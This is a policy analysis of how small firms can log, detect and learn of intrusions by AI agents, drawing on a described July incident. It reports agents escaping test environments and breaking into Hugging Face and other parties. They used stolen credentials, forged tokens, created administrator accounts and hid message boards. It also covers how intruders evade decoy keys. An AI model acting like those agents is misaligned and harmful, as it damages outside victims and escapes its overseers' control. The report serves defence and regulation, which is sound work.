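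Hiring an investigator seems to be at least as hard as paying for one, and may be harder. When the World Economic Forum asked organisations of all sizes for their greatest challenges, 45% chose a shortage of skills and 30% a lack of funds. Among those that rated their own resilience as insufficient, 85% lacked the staff they needed, compared with 22% of those that rated it as high. However, an understaffed security team will naturally rate itself lower.

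Insurance can give a small firm access to investigators it could not employ itself. In the UK, 55% of small businesses have some cover for cyber incidents, but only 15% have a dedicated policy. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business took out cover mainly to get professional advice, because "I'm just on my own". Yet only about half of insured businesses say they would tell their insurer about an incident, so many might never use this help.

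### No model ready for the analysis

When hosted models refused to process its attack logs, Hugging Face could switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident. Few small firms seem close to doing this. About 21% of UK businesses had adopted any AI tools by late 2025, compared with 45% of large ones. Most organisations interviewed did not use AI for defence. One small business wanted AI products to have something like an accountant's qualification before it would give one access to its spreadsheets.

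A small firm may still have a large log to analyse after an intrusion, because the number of actions depends mostly on the attacker. Agents that try thousands of commands against a large platform could do the same to a firm with five servers.

Nobody has clearly established how large a model is needed to analyse intrusion logs. In the comments below Hugging Face's announcement, a reader asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be enough for victims without a powerful server. Another replied that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used, would run on "4 sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop machines for AI. Neither reader reported testing a model. Someone could test this by giving both models the same intrusion log and comparing what each missed.

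### No contacts at the AI companies

OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence within a day of OpenAI finding the credentials. They already had a business relationship, and each had security staff who could understand the other's findings. A small firm that found an unfamiliar hostname in its logs might not recognise it as an AI company's. Even if it did, it might have only a customer support address to write to.

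Survey figures on reporting suggest that this would be a problem. Among UK businesses that noticed a breach or attack, 40% reported the most disruptive one outside the business. Excluding those that told only their IT or security provider, 26% reported it to a bank or card company, 6% to the police and fewer than 0.5% to the National Cyber Security Centre. Telling a bank makes sense after fraud, but a bank can't search an AI company's transcripts. Of the businesses that reported to nobody, 72% thought the incident too minor and 10% did not know whom to tell.

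An AI developer may also fail to reach the organisation affected. Three days after sending its notices in July, Anthropic had not reached one of the three organisations its model had broken into. A firm without a monitored security address could easily mistake such a message for phishing, especially if it asked about passwords.

### What would it cost a firm of 30 people?

The prices in this example are round assumptions, so only the large differences matter. The firm has 30 laptops and five servers or cloud services. Together they produce 3 GB of logs a day, or about 1,100 GB a year.

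| Item | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Storing the last 12 months of logs | £0.02 per GB per month | £260 a year |
| Making the logs searchable, with alerts | £2 per GB collected | £2,200 a year |
| One employee on watch at all times | £60,000 a year per person | £320,000 a year |
| A hired monitoring service | £15 per employee per month | £5,400 a year |
| Four desktop machines for an open-weight model | £4,500 each | £18,000 once |
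| Renting eight AI processors for three days | £2.50 an hour each | £1,440 per incident |

Storage is the cheapest item by far. Deleting logs after 90 days would reduce its cost to about £65 a year, saving the firm less than £200. Even if the real price were ten times the assumed one, the saving would be under £2,000.

Employing staff to monitor systems around the clock is expensive because each post takes more than five people to fill. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 37.5 hours a week for 44 weeks covers 1,650 of them, so one post needs 8,760 / 1,650 ≈ 5.3 people. A firm of 30 would have to hire more than one extra person for every six it has. The hired service could raise its price nearly sixtyfold before the firm would save money by employing its own monitoring staff.

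The service can charge so little because many customers share each analyst. If 100 firms shared the cost of one chair, each would pay £3,200 a year and get an average of 14 minutes of an analyst's time a day. That is enough to check four or five alerts at three minutes each, but not even one at Elastic's old figure of 30 minutes. A cheap service therefore depends on good automatic triage, and a buyer should ask how many of its alerts a person would read.

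Suppose the open-weight model has 700 billion parameters and stores each in four bits, or half a byte. It would need 350 GB of memory for the parameters alone, and more while running. Four machines with 128 GB each would provide 512 GB. Buying these machines would become cheaper than renting processors only after 900 hours of use, so renting makes more sense for a firm that expects a serious intrusion once in several years. The firm would still need someone who could set up the model, ideally someone who had learned how before the intrusion.

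A small health or social care business in the UK survey reported that, under economic pressure, it could not simply say "here's 18 grand, go and buy new computer systems". Such a business would probably buy ordinary computers before machines to run a model that might go unused for years.

Owners may also have compared the price of the hired service with what incidents usually cost. Among micro and small businesses whose worst incident had a real outcome, such as lost files or money, the median cost was £560, and only 5% put it above £14,440. About 46% of small businesses notice an incident in a year, and among businesses of all sizes that notice one, about 19% have such an outcome. A small firm would therefore have roughly a 9% chance of an incident with a real outcome each year. Even if each one cost £14,440, the expected cost would be about £1,260 a year, well below the price of the service.

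This calculation probably makes monitoring look less worthwhile than it is. The survey cannot measure rare disasters well, as the department acknowledges, and a single loss of several hundred thousand pounds would change the average considerably. Businesses also cannot report the cost of intrusions they never noticed. Some of the harm falls on others. If an intruder uses a small firm's server to attack another company, the other company may bear most of the cost.

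### Two outside parties in the July incident

Something like this happened to two little-known parties in July. Agents used the systems or accounts of both in order to attack others.

One was the Modal customer whose application anyone could reach without a login. OpenAI says the application related to a hacking benchmark called CyberGym, and that agents used it to query other services with exposed credentials, pass requests through short-lived connections and publish results in public Hugging Face repositories. Modal confirmed that its own platform and the barriers between its customers were not breached.

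The other party held an account with the storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. By 9 July the agents had an already public credential for this account. Until 13 July they used the account to store stolen credentials, replies from other services and attack files. One agent also used it to add a new label to a container image in an existing repository. On 19 or 20 July, OpenAI began what it calls a controlled process to preserve the public files and remove them.

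In its description of the two parties, OpenAI doesn't say how or when either learned what had happened. Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from the machine at Modal during the intrusion, but this doesn't show whether anyone had told the customer by then. The customer may have heard from the platform or from OpenAI, or may have noticed the strange files.

We cannot conclude that either party kept poor logs. Even good logs might not have helped the account holder much, because the agents logged in with a valid credential. OpenAI also doesn't say how many people either party has, so either could be a single researcher or part of a large company.

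Both parties had left something open, an application in one case and a credential in the other. An inventory would have helped them more than a better alarm. But organisations of any size can make this mistake. OpenAI had given many of its own agents a shared login, and an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in one public dataset.

### Does size explain the difference?

OpenAI's experience shows that money and tools are not enough to detect an intrusion quickly. The company had monitoring that raised alerts, people on call and transcripts complete enough to reconstruct the attack later, but it still took nine days to make the connection. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. A firm with two administrators would easily notice 22 more if someone checked the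 list of accounts.

Small firms have other advantages. OpenAI's early findings did not reach the leaders who handled the July response, whereas in a firm of 30 the person who notices something odd may sit next to the person who can switch off the server. Small firms also have less to monitor. If the laptops run for eight hours a day and the five servers run constantly, the firm has 360 machine-hours a day. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of clean hours would give about seven false alerts a day, compared with 1,000 for the company with 50,000 machine-hours described earlier. If each alert takes three minutes to check, one person could check all seven in just over 20 minutes.

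Many small firms also run little of their own technology. If a firm's email, accounts and files are all on managed cloud services, the providers' security teams maintain the systems and usually keep logs that the firm could not have produced itself. The firm still has to know that these logs exist and save them before they expire. It also depends on the providers to notice an intrusion, and they may not do so when the intruder logs in with a stolen password.

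Lack of attention probably explains missing logs better than size does, since storing a year of logs costs so little. In the UK survey, security is a low priority at 30% of micro businesses and at none of the large ones. Practices can also change while size stays the same. The share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41% in a single year.

Small organisations are at the greatest disadvantage where a task needs the same number of staff whatever the organisation's size. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 5.3 employees, which is 18% of the workforce at a company of 30 and about 0.02% at a company of 30,000. Hiring a monitoring service reduces this gap a great deal, but its analysts will know the company's systems less well than its own staff would.

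Reconstruction has a similar fixed cost, and here OpenAI's resources did help. Once it had recognised the problem, it could rebuild its systems, hire CrowdStrike and give outside reviewers about $400,000 worth of model use. Five weeks later it published a timeline with many events dated to the minute. A firm of 30 might well notice an odd login sooner than OpenAI, but it would have much more trouble finding out what the intruder had done.

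## What would help small organisations?

A firm of 30 people can afford to store a year of logs but not to employ someone to watch them all night. It needs protection that works unattended, or that a supplier, a government or an AI developer provides to many firms at once.

### Logs that are on by default

The cheapest log is one that a cloud provider keeps without any action by the customer, who can search the entries later.

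Providers have sometimes charged extra for useful log entries. In June 2023 the US State Department noticed that a group linked to China was reading its email, which it kept on Microsoft's servers. The group had reached about 25 organisations. The department detected the intrusion through log entries that show when someone opens an item in a mailbox. At the time, Microsoft supplied these entries only to customers with a premium licence. In July, after much criticism, Microsoft announced that it would give standard customers more detailed logs at no extra charge. It also extended the standard storage period from 90 to 180 days.

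The longer period would help a victim that learns of an intrusion late. When Anthropic sent its notices on 27 July 2026, a 180-day log would have reached back to 28 January, far enough to cover all three intrusions. A log of that length would have been too short for the January intrusion, which Anthropic found in August.

Free logs can also omit reads of stored files. Amazon's cloud service keeps a free 90-day history of changes to an account, but it records who reads stored files only if the customer turns on that logging and pays for it. Google's cloud service always records administrators' changes, but for most of its products it records reads only if the customer asks for them. An agent that used a stolen key to copy a customer list might therefore leave nothing in the default log. A small firm would benefit from spending an afternoon checking which of its services record reads.

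Somebody also has to know how to use the log entries. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, lists a logging guide for technical staff at agencies and enterprises with Microsoft's E3 or G3 licences or better. A firm where the office manager handles security may have neither the licence nor the staff. For such a firm, default logs are mainly useful after something else has alerted it to a possible intrusion.

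### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential can raise that alarm, and it costs almost nothing. The security company Thinkst gives away working Amazon keys that have no permissions. The owner saves one in a settings file on a server, next to the real keys. If anyone tries to use it, Amazon logs the attempt, and Thinkst's software emails the owner with the time and the network address.

The July agents would probably have set off decoys quickly, because they tested the credentials they found. OpenAI describes an agent that found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the tokens with other agents. This happened at 09:41 UTC on 10 July, 19 hours before the first access to Hugging Face's production machines.

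A decoy key inside Hugging Face's systems would have been even more informative than decoys left in public, which strangers also test. The agents' first successful attack made a worker machine return its settings, so a fake key among them would have come back with the real ones. An agent had posted the captured credentials on the message board by 05:04 on 11 July. If any agent had then tried the fake key, Hugging Face could have had an alarm about 11 hours before the agents ran their first command on its systems, and that alarm would have had almost no innocent explanation.

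How well decoys work depends on how the intruder behaves. Suppose a server holds five real keys and five decoys that all look equally promising. An intruder that tries all ten is certain to set off an alarm, but one that stops at the first working key has only a 50% chance of doing so, because it never touches a decoy if its first pick is real.

Careful intruders can avoid some decoys. An Amazon key's identifier encodes its account number, so anyone with a list of known decoy accounts can recognise their keys without using them. A criminal could give an agent such a list. An alert emailed at night is also little use unless it wakes someone who can switch off the server.

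### Free government tools

Governments have tried to give small organisations a complete logging system. The best-known example is Logging Made Easy, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed. A small program on each computer sends that computer's logs to a central server, where open-source software looks for suspicious patterns and raises alerts. CISA (2025) recommended it for small and medium-sized organisations that would otherwise have little or no ability to detect attacks.

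Both governments have now dropped Logging Made Easy. CISA (2023) announced that the NCSC had stopped supporting the tool on 31 March 2023 and urged anyone still using the old version to be careful. CISA relaunched it that October and extended it from Windows to Linux and Apple computers, but retired it on 22 May 2026, seven weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. According to the notice on the page for CISA's *Logging Made Easy*, the agency made that decision after reviewing its services against its "strategic priorities and statutory mission".

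Organisations may keep using Logging Made Easy, but CISA no longer maintains it. New users should probably not start with it, because an unrepaired flaw is a serious risk in a program that collects logs from every machine. The open-source tools inside it, Wazuh and Elastic's software, are still available separately, but organisations would have to do the difficult setup that Logging Made Easy was meant to simplify.

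It is hard to tell how much the tool helped while it lasted. CISA's tests showed that it could detect some simulated attacks, but not how often an understaffed firm noticed a real one. The software was free, but the firm still had to provide a server and someone to read the alerts.

CISA still lists other free resources, including a tool with guidance on containing and removing intruders. In the UK, the NCSC runs a free service, Early Warning, which notifies registered organisations when it receives signs that their network may be compromised. Early Warning suits a small firm better than a logging system because the firm only has to register its addresses and read its email.

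### Hired detection

A monitoring service costs more, but it has staff on duty at night. The service installs a program on the firm's computers and collects alerts from the firm's cloud accounts, and its analysts check the serious ones. At the price assumed earlier, a firm of 30 people would pay £5,400 a year.

The weekend intrusion at Hugging Face is a good reason to have someone on call, since an analyst who looked at the alerts on Saturday evening might have stopped the agents before they became administrators of several clusters. This evidence is indirect, though. There are few good public figures on how much these services reduce harm at small firms, and the companies that sell the services hold most of the data.

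The contract with a monitoring service matters at least as much as the technology. If the analysts have to phone the owner before they disconnect a server, and the owner is asleep, the intrusion can continue even though they have detected it. The firm should agree in advance which machines the service may disconnect without asking. It should also ask whether the service monitors the firm's cloud accounts, since an agent with a stolen cloud key may never touch an office laptop.

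A monitoring service also needs powerful access to its customers' systems, so an intruder who breaks into the service could reach every customer. A small firm that hires such a service is more likely to come through ordinary incidents well, but it accepts a small chance of a much worse one.

### Help with the analysis

After an intrusion, a firm may have thousands of log lines that nobody on its staff can interpret. A language model could do much of the interpretation if its provider allows it. In July, hosted models refused to process Hugging Face's attack logs. Providers' approved-access programmes are meant to prevent such refusals. Defenders apply, and the provider checks their identity and then places fewer restrictions on their requests.

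OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and said it was helping the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. It also encouraged other defenders to apply. Anthropic has a similar programme. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, quotes a figure of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities identified by participating organisations in that programme's first month.

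That number is impressive, but it measures the search for flaws before an attack and is weak evidence that the programme would help a victim read its logs. The security company PromptArmor doubts that such programmes would fully solve the problem Hugging Face faced, partly because they often loosen restrictions on only some of a provider's models.

Timing is a bigger obstacle for a small firm. OpenAI announced Hugging Face's access on 21 July, eight days after the agents' last recorded action, even though Hugging Face was a well-known company already part of a joint investigation. A builder's merchant that finds an intruder in its network on a Saturday night has no security team to vet and no time to wait for approval. It would make more sense for monitoring services, insurers' investigators and national cyber security agencies to hold the access and use it for their clients.

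Small firms can use an open-weight model without approval, but few would have one ready before they needed it. A shared service could also help with this. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. That would cover roughly 50,000 investigations at the rental price assumed earlier, £1,440 per incident, although Delangue did not propose this use.

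### Does wider access help attackers too?

Delangue wants "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", but a provider cannot reliably tell who is a defender. If 10,000 organisations applied for access and 100 were fronts for attackers, checks that stopped 90% of the fronts would still let ten attackers in. OpenAI warns that as comparable capabilities become more widely available, others may deliberately use them for attacks.

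How much those ten attackers gain depends on what the access allows. Hugging Face decoded its logs with GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. Attackers can do the same, so a hosted model that refuses to explain a captured script hinders them very little, but it may leave a victim without help during an attack. There is a good case for letting ordinary customers do this kind of analysis, with some limits on requests to repair or improve the script.

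Providers have good reason to keep strict checks on the use of models to find unknown flaws in other people's software, and to log how approved users behave. The strongest hosted models may be well ahead of anything an attacker can download for this work, so each mistaken approval matters more than it would for incident analysis. Treating the two kinds of work differently would suit small firms, which are far more likely to need an explanation of what happened to their server than a new way to attack one. It won't work perfectly, because an attacker can use an exact explanation of why an attack failed to fix it.

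### Notification by the developer

None of these measures helps much when the intruder logs in with a valid password, takes data and leaves. The victim may then find out only if the agent's developer tells them, as Anthropic did.

Notification costs the victim nothing, and a good notice could also give them much of the reconstruction. The developer has the agent's transcript, so it can list the times, the accounts and addresses the agent used, the files it opened and anything it changed. An office manager could hand that list to the firm's IT supplier, who would know which passwords to replace and which records to check. A notice that said only "We have identified a potential issue involving your systems" would give the supplier almost nothing to work with.

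The developer also has to choose whom to tell. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. The agents relayed traffic through one of the four, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. OpenAI promised to keep notifying "service owners directly". But a storage platform's customer may never learn that agents used their account unless the platform passes the message on.

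OpenAI's plan for future incidents includes settling who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate". That wording allows for sensible exceptions, but also for leaving affected parties uninformed.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents mostly require a developer to report them to an authority. Older breach-notification laws protect the people whose data an intruder took, but they place the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data.

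| Law | What triggers a report | Who must hear, and how fast | Must the developer tell the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's new AI office, within 72 hours | No |
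| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable models | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data | The data protection authority, within 72 hours in most cases; the people affected, if the risk to them is high | No, unless it was handling the data for the victim |
| California's data breach law | Theft of certain personal data | The residents affected, within 30 days | No, unless it was keeping the data for the victim |

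SB 53 sets a high threshold for a critical safety incident. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July intrusion injured nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether forged tokens and hidden message boards count as such deception. A quiet break-in at a company with a few hundred database rows would almost certainly fall outside the definition.

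Even when a developer reports an incident, the victim may not benefit. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a firm could not get one through a public records request. Under New York's shorter deadline, the state would learn of the incident sooner, but the act does not require anyone to tell the victim.

In Europe, Nemko Digital notes that providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to an authority. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, specifically covers serious cyber security breaches and gives providers five days to send the authority a first report.

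Breach-notification laws leave a gap when the intruder is an AI agent. Lawmakers expected intruders to be criminals, who would be unlikely to tell the victim, so the duties begin when the hacked organisation becomes aware of the breach. If an agent copies a small clinic's patient records and nobody tells the clinic, the clinic won't know it has a breach to report and its patients will hear nothing, even if the agent's developer has known for weeks.

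### The European inquiries

The European Commission has been trying to establish whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by 31 July. On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. MLex (2026) reported that by early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies and was working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency.

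*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes more pointed questions in October about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A company that breaks the Act's rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual sales.

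Whether the Commission can impose one depends largely on an exemption. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory that tests an agent in a sandbox seems to be exempt. The Act does not specify what happens if the agent gets out and attacks a real company.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises two opposing views from a Euronews report. An unnamed Commission official said that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks that the Act clearly does not cover testing and that it is "a bit of a stretch"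 to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

Scannell's reading fits the wording better for OpenAI's research model, which drove most of the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release that model and an escape does not supply it to customers. His argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 commercially, and agents running on it also executed code on a Hugging Face machine and copied private data. The Commission could argue that the exemption had already ended for that model, though the tested version had fewer safeguards than the one on sale. The Commission has also told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, which would greatly narrow the exemption.

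Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to state its interpretation soon. The Commission plans to judge each case separately, which he considers too uncertain. He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption does cover escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, argues that the Act cannot be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" for agents that escape.

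The result matters less to victims than the size of the fines suggests, because they would not receive the money. They might gain more from the Commission's questions. According to Stanciuc, it asked the companies whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. So in October, months after the intrusions, the Commission apparently still had no complete list of victims, and a small European organisation that had been attacked could not have counted on hearing from it.

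### The Paris Call

Governments and companies have also promised to warn each other. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which France published on 9 November, includes a promise of shared alerts and declares that advanced AI should be safe, secure and widely available. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that participants in earlier talks in Paris had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents.

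*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed. Google and Meta did not sign, although models from both had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call has no means of enforcement. The Call also sets no deadline for an alert.

Shared alerts could still help. When Anthropic found its first break-ins in July, its warning to Irregular led to the discovery of cases at other developers within days. An alert system would make such discoveries depend less on companies happening to use the same contractor. But it would mainly help laboratories and governments learn from one another, and an alert sent to ten AI companies and six governments might not reach the firm whose database an agent copied.

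### Should developers have to tell victims?

The case for a legal duty to notify the victim is strong when a developer has confirmed that its agent got into the victim's system. The developer may be the only party that knows. Stolen credentials often keep working until the victim replaces them, so each day the developer waits leaves the victim exposed to anyone else who finds them. The victim's customers may also have a right to be told, but only once the victim knows.

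Such a duty has a precedent in the GDPR, under which a company that processes data for another must tell the other company about a breach without undue delay. A similar rule could apply to a developer whose agent caused the breach. A deadline of 72 hours looks feasible, since Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and sent its notices the following Monday.

Developers could reasonably object that they may not know whom to notify, because a transcript can show a network address without showing who rents the machine behind it. A duty to notify could also produce too many notices. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets, and if every scan required a notice, 9,000 organisations would get one and most would have nothing to do about it. The duty could instead cover only successful access or changes. When the developer cannot identify the customer, it could be allowed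 to notify the hosting company, provided that the hosting company has to pass the notice on.

Early notices may also be wrong, or may reveal a flaw before anyone has repaired it. OpenAI got several details wrong in its first public account in July. But a list of exposed passwords is useful to the victim even if the developer later corrects its account of how the agent got them. Many breach laws already allow a delay when the police ask for one, and a duty on developers could allow the same.

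The most serious objection is that a duty might discourage developers from looking for intrusions. A notice gives the victim evidence for a lawsuit, and a nonprofit has already sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach, in a case OpenAI calls completely without merit. A developer that never searches its old transcripts has nothing to report, and Anthropic's January intrusion came to light only because the company went back to its records a second time.

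A rule that applied only to known intrusions would therefore give developers some reason not to look for them. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by also requiring developers to keep test transcripts for a fixed period and search them for access to outside systems. They could offer lower penalties to developers that find and report their own cases. Both measures would cost developers money, and someone independent would have to check the searches, because a report of no intrusions could mean either that none happened or that the search missed them.

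Finally, the victim has to trust that the notice isn't phishing. Developers could publish a case number on their own websites and send a copy of the notice through a national agency. A UK firm registered with Early Warning could then receive it from an address it already knows.
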